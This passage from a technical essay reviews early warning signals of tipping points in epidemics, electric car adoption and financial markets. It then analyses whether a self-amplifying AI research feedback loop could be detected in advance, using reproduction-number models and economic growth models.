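cases. (For R = 0.5, this is the same sum as for the research improvements that each led to others worth half as much.) Outbreaks therefore get larger while the disease still can't sustain itself.

The recovery rate falls as well. Drake, Brett and colleagues derive it from the standard epidemic model in *The statistics of epidemic transitions* (2019). Without births and deaths, the recovery rate is k = γ(1 − R), where γ is the rate at which infected people stop being infectious. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* gives the variance of the number of infected people as (ε/γ)/(1 − R)², where ε is the rate at which cases arrive from outside. The table assumes that people are infectious for ten days on average.

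| R | Average outbreak | Days for extra cases to halve | Average number infected, relative to R = 0.5 | Variance, relative to R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 69 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 693 | 50 | 2,500 |

The variance grows 25-fold between R = 0.5 and R = 0.9. It would grow only fivefold if the noise had constant strength, but more cases mean more chance events, so the noise gets stronger too. The average also rises, as it usually does when a population emerges through a transcritical bifurcation. *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* includes the average among ten candidate warning signals.

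Health officials can also rearrange the formula to estimate R as 1 minus 1 divided by the average outbreak size. But outbreak sizes vary much more as R approaches 1. If the number of people infected by each case follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of outbreak size is 2 when R is 0.5 and 30 when R is 0.9. A single large outbreak is therefore weak evidence that R has risen. In the winter of 2014–15, measles spread from a theme park in California and infected 147 people in the United States. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* found that the spread after the initial event was consistent with earlier years, but could not exclude an increase in R.

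An epidemic may also start well after R passes 1, because a chain of infections can still die out by chance. Drake and colleagues point out that the disease can stay rare for some time while conditions become more favourable to it. When a chain does take hold, the epidemic can be large and sudden, even though the bifurcation is gradual.

### Diseases that came back slowly

Early warning signals have done best on diseases that returned over several years. *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020) reported the first empirical test of the theory on a returning disease. The signals could have given 6 to 24 months' notice there, as treatment gradually lost its effect, according to *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2023). That review also describes a combination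 of indicators that could have given four years' notice of England's 2004 mumps outbreak.

The same combination flagged nearly all of the 37 American states that had whooping cough outbreaks, but also 30 to 50% of the 12 that didn't. Most of its alarms were correct largely because three quarters of the states had outbreaks.

Of the 37 studies that Delecroix and colleagues collected, 36 found significant signs of slowing before an outbreak started or ended. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because more than half of the studies used only simulated data, and the share of outbreaks that the signals caught ranged from 3% to 100%. Only ten studies measured lead time, and only one reported a false-positive rate. Delecroix and colleagues also suspect that researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

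Early warning signals can't be expected to work in two situations. When a new pathogen jumps from animals to people, there is no earlier record to analyse. And if doctors start reporting a larger share of cases, the data can look as if the disease were spreading more easily. Improvements in satellites caused a similar problem in data on the Amazon.

### The second wave of COVID-19

COVID-19 provided a much larger test, because many countries controlled a first wave in spring 2020 and then had a second. In *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) estimated R from daily case reports in 27 European countries and analysed the period from R's lowest point after the first wave to its next peak. For each country they computed ten statistics and compared the trends in these with those in 500 artificial series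 whose properties did not change.

Theory predicts a rise in nine of the ten statistics, but of the 270 trends, 22 were significant rises and 61 were significant falls. Eleven countries had no significant rise in any statistic.

The falls were left over from the first wave. When R drops below 1, cases take time to disappear. If 10,000 people are infected, R is 0.5 and people are infectious for ten days, about 800 are still infected after 50 days. An incubation period makes the decline slower still. As cases fall, their fluctuations shrink, so the variance falls too. This can hide the signal of a new wave when R is already climbing back toward 1.

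Dablander and colleagues reproduced this in a simulated population of a million people. They lowered R from 3 to 0.5, held it there for 200 days and then raised it slowly to 1. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave, and did not rise in control runs without one. When they held R at 0.5 for only 50 days, both statistics fell at first, whether or not a second wave was coming. In the real data, R hardly stayed low at all. The median country took 42 days to go from its lowest R to its highest.

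In the fast simulations, the average number of cases fell less when a second wave was coming, so it still distinguished the two situations. But that comparison requires knowing how cases would have fallen without a second wave, which nobody knows during an epidemic. The usual test, which looks for a rising trend, detected almost none of the simulated waves in the realistic settings.

A second study, *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), tested whether the signals work when their assumptions hold. The researchers selected ten places with good data and measured how fast the reproduction number R had risen and how close the noise was to a normal distribution. They classed Austria, Luxembourg, Singapore, South Korea, Victoria (Australia) and Veneto (Italy) as roughly fitting the theory, and Denmark, Israel, Japan and Nepal as not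 fitting it.

In the first group, variance had an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 or 0.71, depending on the method used to remove the trend. That is better than chance but far from reliable. Autocorrelation had an area of about 0.52, close to chance. In the second group, the area for variance was 0.20 or 0.09, so variance usually moved in the wrong direction.

The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week for about 600,000 people. Even that may be an overestimate, because Proverbio and colleagues dated the second wave from the first day on which R was almost certainly above 1, so R may have crossed 1 before the warning. The result also depends on the method. In Dablander and colleagues' analysis, one statistic rose in Luxembourg and four fell.

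Evidence from later COVID-19 waves was mixed. *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness in data from 24 countries. It concluded that the combination can predict rapid increases in cases, but that its reliability depends on how much slowing down occurs in each wave.

Dablander and colleagues suggest that estimating R and forecasting when it will pass 1 may take about as little effort as using early warning signals and work better. They add that even this threshold is a poor trigger for action, because in several European countries R rose above 1 and then fell again without a second wave.

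### Electric cars

New technologies often spread through feedback. As more people buy electric cars, manufacturers learn to make batteries more cheaply and companies install more chargers, which gives the next buyer more reason to choose an electric car. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* describes these loops in the British market, along with opposing forces such as lobbying by established firms. At some level of adoption, the loops might overwhelm the opposing forces, and the switch to electric cars would then continue by itself.

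Chris Boulton and Timothy Lenton, who had reported signs of slowing in the Amazon, looked for them in this market with Joshua Buxton. They call these signs "early opportunity signals" because the tipping point is desirable (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025, *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*). They obtained daily data from 2018 to July 2023 from Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website, and calculated the share of advert views that went to electric cars. Nearly all the adverts were for used cars.

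Interest in electric cars jumped and then subsided on five occasions. The first two jumps followed government announcements, in February and November 2020, of a future ban on new petrol cars. The third coincided with fuel shortages in September 2021, and the last two with rises in fuel prices in March and June 2022. Measuring recovery requires known shocks like these. For each one, the researchers counted the days until interest had fallen three quarters of the way back. This return time grew more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022.

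Boulton and colleagues also used the standard procedure, with a two-year window. Autocorrelation rose with a Kendall's tau of 0.758 (p = 0.016) and variance with a tau of 0.885 (p < 0.001). In some price ranges, such as £10,000 to £20,000, used electric cars' share of views then rose sharply from December 2022. The researchers concluded that interest in these cars was approaching a tipping point and may have crossed it in those ranges.

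The researchers could not test whether the trend in return times was significant because they had only five events. The spikes were hard to remove from the series, and they made the noise different from the kind the theory assumes. Within individual price ranges, most trends were not significant, particularly those in autocorrelation. The researchers also note that looking at an advert takes little effort compared with buying a car.

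In the published peer review, one referee, Lennart Baumgärtner, objected that a single spike affects every two-year window that contains it. The first window contains none of the five spikes and the window ending in July 2022 contains four, so both statistics would probably rise even if the market's stability had not changed. Boulton and colleagues replied that the trends persisted with other window lengths, and with narrower smoothing that removed the spikes better.

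Baumgärtner also doubted the significance test, which compared the real series with 10,000 random reorderings. Boulton and colleagues answered that they had reordered the data precisely to destroy its memory. But a reordered series contains no spikes that last several days, so it can't show how often such spikes would produce a rising trend by chance. A better comparison would keep the spikes whole and place them at random dates.

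The longer return times in 2022 could also reflect longer shocks. An announcement is news for a few days, but high fuel prices can last for weeks, and people may keep looking at electric cars while petrol is expensive. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own peak controls for differences between events, but this corrects for the size of a shock, not its duration.

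The other referee, Gianluca Grimalda, called the analysis fascinating but wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to infer a switch to electric cars from a few slow recoveries in advert views. Boulton and colleagues agreed to soften their claims. They also offer a more ordinary explanation for the upturn in 2023. Many people took out three-year leases on new electric cars in 2020. When the leases ended, the extra supply pushed down used prices, a drop that people could have predicted from the number of leases.

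Baumgärtner's most basic question was what a tipping point means for a technology whose sales grow exponentially for decades. In the epidemic model, exponential growth begins once R rises above the threshold of 1. If electric cars have been spreading by themselves for years, there may be no threshold ahead to warn about. A threshold could still lie ahead if subsidies have been driving the growth, but the growth curve alone isn't enough to detect it.

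A later study in *Nature Communications*, by a team that includes Lenton, went beyond adverts to electric vehicle sales in 32 countries from 2016 to 2023. The University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* reports that sales doubled every 1.3 years in the European Union, every year in China and every 1.7 years in the United States. The researchers found that fluctuations in conventional cars' market share grew larger and slower in the years before the pandemic. They concluded that the switch to electric vehicles had become self-propelling in Europe and China.

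This is better evidence than the advert study because it uses actual sales and the switch to electric cars has since advanced considerably. It is weaker as a test of the warning because the researchers knew which markets had moved quickly, as in most historical studies, and because fluctuations in market share tend to grow as a new product gains ground. If buyers rush to beat a subsidy deadline and electric sales rise by a fifth, the share of conventional cars drops by about 0.2 percentage points when electric cars have 1% of the market, and by about 2 points when they have 10%. The variance would grow about a hundredfold between the two cases without any loss of stability.

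The study's other evidence for a tipping point is direct, such as falling sales of conventional cars, a growing choice of electric models and electric car prices that are approaching those of conventional cars. The United States shows why rapid growth is not enough to establish a tipping point. According to newmobility.news' *The point of no return*, the study does not claim that the American market has tipped. After the federal government withdrew purchase incentives in 2025, electric car sales there fell 28% year on year in the first quarter of 2026.

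### Stock-market crashes

Share prices have no obvious resting state. If traders could tell that a price would drift back to its usual level tomorrow, they would trade on it today, and the drift would mostly disappear. Prices therefore move roughly like a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. The lag-1 autocorrelation of a random walk is already close to 1, so it can't rise much further to give a warning. Researchers have to remove the slow movement of prices before looking for slowing in what remains.

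*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) analysed three American stock indices, the German DAX and the British FTSE before major crashes of the past century. Autocorrelation did not show the expected rise, but variance rose strongly in all five markets. The paper explains this with a simple model in which the market's stability (k in the bowl model) stays the same while the random shocks (s) grow, until one of them pushes the market into a crash.

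On this view, rising variance signals greater risk but can't show when a crash will come. Guttal and colleagues acknowledge that it can also give false alarms, since markets often become turbulent and then calm down.

In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2019) reached a slightly more favourable result. They found significant slowing before Black Monday in October 1987, but mixed and insignificant results for the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008.

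The studies therefore disagree less than their titles might suggest. Neither found that slowing reliably precedes crashes, and they disagree mainly about 1987. One success in four is weak support, especially since both studies started from known crashes.

### Testing whether growth has become explosive

Economists have another kind of test, which looks for a loop that has already started. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) developed the best-known version in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*. A bubble is a rise in prices that continues because people expect it to continue. The test fits an equation such as

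p(t) = a + φ p(t − 1) + noise

where p is the price of shares relative to their dividends, and a and φ are constants to estimate. If φ is below 1, disturbances die away. If φ equals 1, the series is a random walk. If φ is above 1, each departure grows larger, which economists call explosive growth. In the notation of the bowl, φ is exp(−kΔ), so φ passes 1 when k passes zero and becomes negative. Early warning signals look for φ rising toward 1, while this test asks whether it has gone past.

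A single fit to the whole record would miss most bubbles, because a recent bubble makes up only a small part of a long series and a boom followed by a collapse looks like a return to normal. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore repeat the fit every month on many windows that end in that month but start at different dates. They keep the strongest evidence of explosive growth and compare it with what a random walk would produce by chance.

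The test picked out well-known booms in monthly data on American shares from 1871 to 2010, including those before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It dated the start of the dot-com boom's explosive phase to late 1995, more than four years before prices peaked in March 2000. This gave years of warning before the crash, but no indication of when it would happen. The test was also late to detect that the boom had become self-amplifying, because explosive growth has to continue for a while before anyone can distinguish it from luck.

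The delay depends on how fast the series grows compared with its noise. Suppose a series starts at 100, grows by 5% per period and receives random shocks with a standard deviation of 5. A common version of the test requires the estimate of φ to exceed 1 by about 1.5 standard errors. A rough calculation gives a delay of 17 periods, using only data from after the growth started and ignoring the effect of the shocks on the path of the series. By then the series has more than doubled. With growth of 2% per period, the delay is about 52 periods, and the series has nearly tripled.

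At the usual 5% threshold, the monthly test gives a false alarm in about one month in 20 when the data follow a random walk. The American record covers 1,680 months, so about 84 would be false alarms if there had never been a bubble. Because the windows overlap, these would come in clusters that could look like short bubbles. Phillips, Shi and Yu count only episodes that last longer than the logarithm of the number of observations, which is about seven months here. This removes many false alarms, but an observer must wait about seven months to confirm a real bubble. Phillips and Shi later proposed a method that keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% over a monitoring period.

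The test can also mistake ordinary growth for a feedback loop. If a firm's output grows 5% a year only because it hires 5% more staff every year, its φ is 1.05. Economists partly avoid this problem by dividing share prices by dividends, which removes growth that comes from company earnings. If a series has nothing suitable to divide by, a researcher can take logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into a straight line. The firm's φ then drops to 1, and a value above 1 would mean that the growth rate was rising.

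## Would an AI feedback loop begin with a tipping point?

In the mathematical models researchers have built so far, an AI feedback loop becomes self-amplifying at a definite threshold. Small disturbances fade more slowly as the loop approaches this threshold, and early warning signals depend on that slowing. But progress does not jump at the threshold, disturbances can take decades to fade even before the loop reaches it, and fast growth in computing power can hide or cancel the slowing.

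### What makes a gain reproduce itself

Burtsev's model tracks a single number, x, which measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. Four quantities determine the effect of an increase in x.

The recursive gain, a, measures how strongly a gain in x speeds up later research. If a is 0.5, AI that makes research tasks 10% cheaper could speed up later research by about 5%. The operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of this speedup that survives the research pipeline. If χ is 0.8, the 5% speedup shrinks to 4%. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), measures how much progress slows because the laboratory has used up some of the easier improvements. If σ is 0.8, the same 10% gain slows further direct progress by about 8%. The delay, τ (tau), is the time before a gain speeds up research. Burtsev uses half a year.

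Suppose that a stroke of luck puts a laboratory slightly ahead of the course it would otherwise have followed. Let y be its lead and v the speed at which x is rising. For a small lead, Burtsev derives

dy/dt = −vσ y(t) + vχa y(t − τ)

The first term shrinks the lead, because a laboratory that is ahead faces harder problems. The second term adds to the lead, because the better AI the laboratory had a time τ ago now helps with research.

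The threshold follows from counting what each bit of lead produces before it disappears. The first term removes the lead at a rate of vσ per year, so a bit of lead lasts 1/(vσ) years on average. In each of those years it generates vχa bits of new lead. Over its lifetime it therefore generates vχa/(vσ), and v cancels:

R_AI = χa/σ

This is a reproduction number, as in an epidemic. In the example above it is 0.8 × 0.5/0.8, or 0.5, so each gain leads to a further gain half as large.

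To find how quickly a lead grows or fades, suppose that it changes as exp(λt), where λ (lambda) is its growth rate. The equation then becomes

λ + vσ = vχa exp(−λτ)

The left side rises with λ and the right side falls, so they meet at only one value. At λ = 0 the left side is vσ and the right side is vχa. If R_AI is exactly 1, these are equal, and the lead neither grows nor fades. If R_AI is above 1, the right side is larger, so the two sides meet at a positive λ and the lead grows. If R_AI is below 1, they meet at a negative λ and the lead fades. Burtsev also shows that no other solution of the equation, such as a growing oscillation, can keep the lead from fading when R_AI is below 1.

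### How gradual the change is

Near the threshold, the growth rate is approximately

λ ≈ vσ(R_AI − 1)/(1 + vσR_AI τ)

It passes smoothly through zero as R_AI passes 1. How fast it moves depends on vσ, the rate at which progress makes further research harder. We can roughly estimate vσ from Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling every year. If progress has held steady only because effort tripled, research has been getting at most three times harder each year, so vσ is at most about 1.1.

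With vσ at 1 per year, a delay of half a year and R_AI at 1.1, the growth rate is 0.1/1.55, or about 0.065 per year. A lead then takes about 15 years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). At the same R_AI, a laboratory with a vσ of 5 per year and a delay of three months would need about 5 years. The table gives the times from the full equation.

| R_AI | What happens to a lead | Time to change e-fold, vσ = 1 and τ = 0.5 | Time to change e-fold, vσ = 5 and τ = 0.25 |
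|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fades | 2.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 0.9 | Fades | 14.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.1 | Grows | 15.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | Grows | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |

So critical slowing down should occur. In the slower laboratory, the time a disturbance takes to fade rises more than fivefold as R_AI goes from 0.5 to 0.9. But an observer would need to follow a disturbance for well over a decade to measure the fade time at 0.9. Above the threshold, a chance 1% lead would grow to 2.7% in 15 years, and normal variation in research would hide it.

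The delay also limits how fast the loop can run. However quickly research proceeds, a lead cannot grow faster than ln(R_AI)/τ per year. With R_AI at 1.1 and a delay of three months, a lead takes at least 2.6 years to grow by a factor of e. Only a higher R_AI or a shorter delay would raise that limit.

### Fast progress far from the threshold

The speed v appears in both terms of the equation for y, so it cancels out of R_AI. A laboratory that buys ten times as many chips may progress much faster, but the ratio between how much its gains help to solve the problem and how much they make it harder stays the same. Burtsev adds that computing power can move the threshold indirectly, for example by letting a laboratory test more of the ideas its AI suggests, which raises χ.

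Speed can also hide the approach of the threshold. If the delay is short enough to ignore, the recovery rate is

k = vσ(1 − R_AI)

Suppose R_AI rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while heavy spending triples vσ from 1 to 3. Then k rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so disturbances fade slightly faster even though the loop has covered more than half the distance to the threshold. Variance and autocorrelation would fall, and an observer who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the loop was moving away from the threshold.

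### Laboratories that cross together

Laboratories hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and sometimes use the same tools, so a gain in one can speed up research in another. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large in the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large in the other. The two together are self-amplifying, although neither is alone, because each gain leads to further gains 1.1 times as large in total. For any number of laboratories, Burtsev arranges these figures in a matrix and uses its spectral radius, which is the factor by which gains eventually multiply with each pass through the whole network.

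In Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that share a lot and work at 80% of the reference effort take 2.8 years to get from broad competence to a much higher level of ability. Three secretive laboratories, one of which starts exactly at its own threshold, take 6.1 years at full effort. These inputs are illustrative too, but the results show why a correct estimate of R_AI for one company could still miss the onset.

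In the two-laboratory example, anyone looking for slowing would miss it by studying only the gap between the laboratories. Subtracting one laboratory from the other removes the trend they share, which is the only part of the data that contains the warning. A gap reproduces by only 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.3, because whatever the leader gains partly helps the follower. With vσ at 1 and no delay, gaps therefore fade quickly, at 0.7 per year, while an advance that both laboratories share grows.

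### Crossings that do not last

Research methods run out of room. Burtsev represents this with a limit, X, on what the current methods can achieve, and sets the hardening rate to

σ = β/(X − x)

where β is a constant, here 2. As x approaches X, σ grows without limit and R_AI falls toward zero. But χ rises as AI gets better at handling the whole research process. R_AI can therefore climb above 1 for a time and then sink again.

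In one scenario, the loop becomes only slightly self-amplifying. With Burtsev's settings (X = 1, a = 3), R_AI starts at 0.75, passes 1 when x reaches about 0.11, peaks near 1.06 and is back below 1 at about x = 0.30. Broad competence comes later, at x = 0.50.

The timing in this scenario is discouraging for early warning signals. Research gets harder slowly at the start, with vσ at about 0.08 per year, so a disturbance takes about 50 years to shrink by a factor of e, but the loop reaches its threshold in less than three years. Recovery does slow in the equations, but the variance would not have time to respond. In the two scenarios with stronger loops, R_AI starts at 1.5 and 3.75, so the loop amplifies itself from the first day and there is no crossing to warn about.

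### The same threshold in economics

Economists arrived at nearly the same condition before the current generation of AI. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered a machine that improves itself, with an ability A that changes as

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

φ (phi) measures the returns to ability the machine has already accumulated. If φ is negative, each improvement makes the next one harder to get, and the growth rate fades toward zero. If φ is zero, growth is exponential. If φ is positive, the growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. With A₀ at 1, that time is 10 units away if φ is 0.1 and 100 if φ is 0.01, so a loop just past the threshold looks like exponential growth for a long time.

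Burtsev's equation reduces to this one if there is no delay and a, χ and σ stay constant. Then φ equals χa − σ, which is positive exactly when R_AI is above 1.

Nobody expects a real machine to reach infinity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the equation would not reach it by any given date either if each pass round the loop took some minimum time, because only a limited number of passes would fit before then. Growth could still accelerate enormously, and the paper suggests that exponential growth at human speed might give way to much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally to a plateau. It also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since the returns may change later.

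Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms directly, by making it harder or easier, and indirectly, by making the AI that does the searching more capable. Progress accelerates by itself if the elasticities for these two effects add up to more than 1, which means the indirect one must be larger than 1 minus the direct one. The indirect elasticity corresponds to χa, and 1 minus the direct elasticity to σ.

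A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues found that the loops are still too weak to be self-amplifying. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to be self-amplifying. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI that scored 16 points higher than an early-2025 model, or about 9% per point. The equivalent of R_AI is then 0.09/0.15, or 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

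A single reproduction number may be too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI researchers must wait for humans to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips must cover more tasks. Lasting acceleration without more people or chips therefore requires a return above 1 on both.

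Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulated draws, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Impressive new abilities are therefore weak evidence that the loop has become self-amplifying. If the lower return is 1.07, the onset would be almost undetectable, because in the long run each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5%.

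### When output pays for more computing power

The loops so far run through research alone. In another version of the model by Aghion and colleagues, ideas raise output, people invest part of the output in machines, and machines do some of the research. Let p be the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when ideas increase by 1%, and q the percentage by which ideas eventually rise when the stock of machines increases by 1%. A 1% gain in ideas then returns as a gain of p × q percent, and growth explodes if p × q is above 1. The two factors are

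p = e/(1 − m)

q = h/(1 − j)

where e is the percentage gain in output from 1% more ideas, m and h are the shares of production and research tasks that machines do, and j measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If m, h and j are all one half, p is 2e and q is 1, so growth explodes if e is above one half. Neither production nor research has to be fully automatic. Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.

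Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this to an economy with several research sectors that help each other. In a column about the work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Long-run growth doubles at 8%. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating one in final goods production.

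This model has no bottlenecks, so 13% is probably too low for the real economy. The doubling at 8% matters more for early warning, because growth would speed up markedly before the threshold and statisticians could see that without studying fluctuations in growth. The column notes that an economy that has only just crossed the threshold might take many decades to show an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loops to the research loop. In their condition, three terms must sum to more than 1:

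- the research loop alone
- the loop in which AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data
- the loop in which AI raises output, which pays for more computing power for research

With the research loop at 0.6, the other two loops need to supply 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in training compute raises their capability index by about 6.5%. Compute alone would therefore close the gap if each extra point on the index raised spending on training compute by about 6% (0.4/6.5). This is only an illustration. Investors, rather than customers, pay for most of the laboratories' spending, and Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much improvements in AI raise output.

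### What sort of transition is this?

The onset resembles a transcritical bifurcation more than a fold. The recovery rate falls to zero in proportion to the distance left to the threshold, as it does when a disease becomes able to spread, and a small step past the threshold produces only a small change. The onset is also reversible. If human reviewers fell behind and χ dropped, the loop would return below the threshold, although the laboratory would keep its gains. The onset is a tipping point only in the weak sense that the system moves onto a different course.

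The likeness to a transcritical bifurcation is incomplete, because there is no second resting state to take over, and arguably no first one either. A healthy lake returns to its usual level of algae after a disturbance, but a laboratory's ability has no usual level to return to. In Burtsev's equation, a disturbance fades relative to a rising trend, which an observer has to estimate from the data. Any part of the trend that the observer fails to remove can cause a false alarm, as in the simulated growth curves.

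Watching the pace of progress instead of its level might seem to solve this, because the pace can have a resting value. Suppose that outside inputs such as staff and chips raise the pace by a fraction n each year. Hardening, less the help from the loop, lowers it by vσ(1 − R_AI) each year. The pace settles where the two are equal:

vσ(1 − R_AI) = n

But if there is no delay, the left side is also the recovery rate, so the recovery rate is n whether R_AI is 0.2 or 0.99. As the loop strengthens, the pace rises just enough to cancel the slowing.

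A delay restores part of the slowdown in recovery. If inputs grow by a factor of e each year and the delay is half a year, the calculated recovery rate falls from 0.63 per year when R_AI is 0.5 to 0.18 when it is 0.9. The steady rate of progress rises fivefold over the same range, so anyone who could detect the slower recovery would already have noticed the faster progress.

The theory also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with recovery, but Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, computing power would double about 25 times before a disturbance faded in the slower laboratory in the table at an R_AI of 0.9. The theory also requires the noise to stay equally strong. If the effect of luck grows in proportion to the amount of research, doubling the pace of research doubles the size of the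 jolts and quadruples the variance, even though the loop hasn't changed.

Conditions should also keep moving in one direction. Burtsev points out that human review, experiments and secure testing can become bottlenecks as output grows, so χ may fall just when a laboratory is expanding fastest. Fast expansion does not cause rate-induced tipping in Burtsev's simplest model, because v does not affect the threshold.

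### Bottlenecks and breakthroughs

Some economists doubt that the loop will ever reach its threshold. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth is limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Aghion and colleagues add that AI might remove the limits of human researchers without making good ideas more plentiful.

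Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related objection. The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In practice, extra researchers help only if people can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. The paper still predicts that automation will produce a technological explosion, so its objection concerns the explosion's timing and speed.

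Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck can end an acceleration. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then cutting that process's computing needs by 90% reduces the total to 55% of its original level. Cutting them to zero reduces the total only to 50%. The early gains speed up research, but the later ones add little, so progress goes through what they call a growth spurt.

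Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but find that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough. The dispute is therefore largely about the speed of automation. Either way, a bottleneck that holds the loop just below its threshold would be a problem for early warning signals. Recovery would slow as R_AI rose to, say, 0.95, and speed up again as R_AI fell. During the rise, an observer would correctly detect that the loop was nearing its threshold, but the onset would never come.

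Breakthroughs cause the opposite error. In Burtsev's model, R_AI is proportional to X − x, the room for progress left in current methods. If R_AI is 0.8 with 0.4 of room left, a new architecture that adds 0.2 raises it to 1.2 at once, with no early warning. R_AI then drifts back below 1 as researchers use up the new room. Disturbances fade most slowly just after R_AI falls below 1, so the statistics would give their clearest signal after the self-amplifying period had ended.

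## Do the available data allow the test?

Testing for slowing recovery in AI research requires a data series that tracks the state of the feedback loop, contains enough observations, and lasts much longer than a disturbance takes to fade. No public series comes close to meeting these requirements. Companies' daily records contain enough observations but probably don't go back far enough.

Nobody appears to have published a test for early warning signals in AI progress or AI-driven growth. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites the 2009 review of these signals by Scheffer and colleagues, but it concerns thresholds beyond which people come to depend on AI irreversibly. The closest test on AI data is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, to four measures of AI ability, and checked how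 well each curve predicted later models. Three of the four measures had sped up. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, this tested only the trend, and early warning signals depend on what remains after the trend is removed.

### What there is to measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets a new value when a model comes out. Epoch AI counts 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every 53 days, and finds that the record rose by 14 points a year.

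The 13 scores lie close to a straight line, and their departures from it have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The published uncertainty intervals imply a measurement error of about 1.4 points for a typical model in the group, so the departures could be entirely measurement error. (The measurement error can exceed the scatter because models share benchmarks, so their errors are partly correlated.) The lag-1 autocorrelation of the departures is 0.02, with a standard error of nearly 0.3, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

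A series of records also hides downward fluctuations, because it leaves out disappointing models and pauses until the next record. Epoch AI's full table has more than 200 models, but most are small, cheap or well behind the leaders, so we can learn little about the leading laboratories from fluctuations among them.

The other well-known public series is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave new estimates for 14 models, and a statistical study in October covered 26. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models only some time after release, and others never.

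Economic series are longer. The United States has quarterly productivity figures from 1947, monthly employment figures from 1939, and monthly figures for some kinds of investment. But only about 15 quarters, or 48 months, have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the earlier data contain almost no information about a feedback loop that runs through modern AI.

Daily records would include how much people use a model, how many changes programmers make to a company's code, and how many experiments its researchers run. Chan and colleagues propose related measures inside companies, such as software that tracks how researchers spend their time. That software still has to be built and would raise privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate the number of researchers and the division of computing power from public sources, but these estimates would not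 be daily.

### How many observations a test needs

Suppose an observer wants to detect a rise in lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 between two separate windows. The test should give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detect a real rise 80% of the time. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n observations as about √((1 − ρ²)/n). The two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so each window needs

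n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.75 + 0.51)/0.2² ≈ 195

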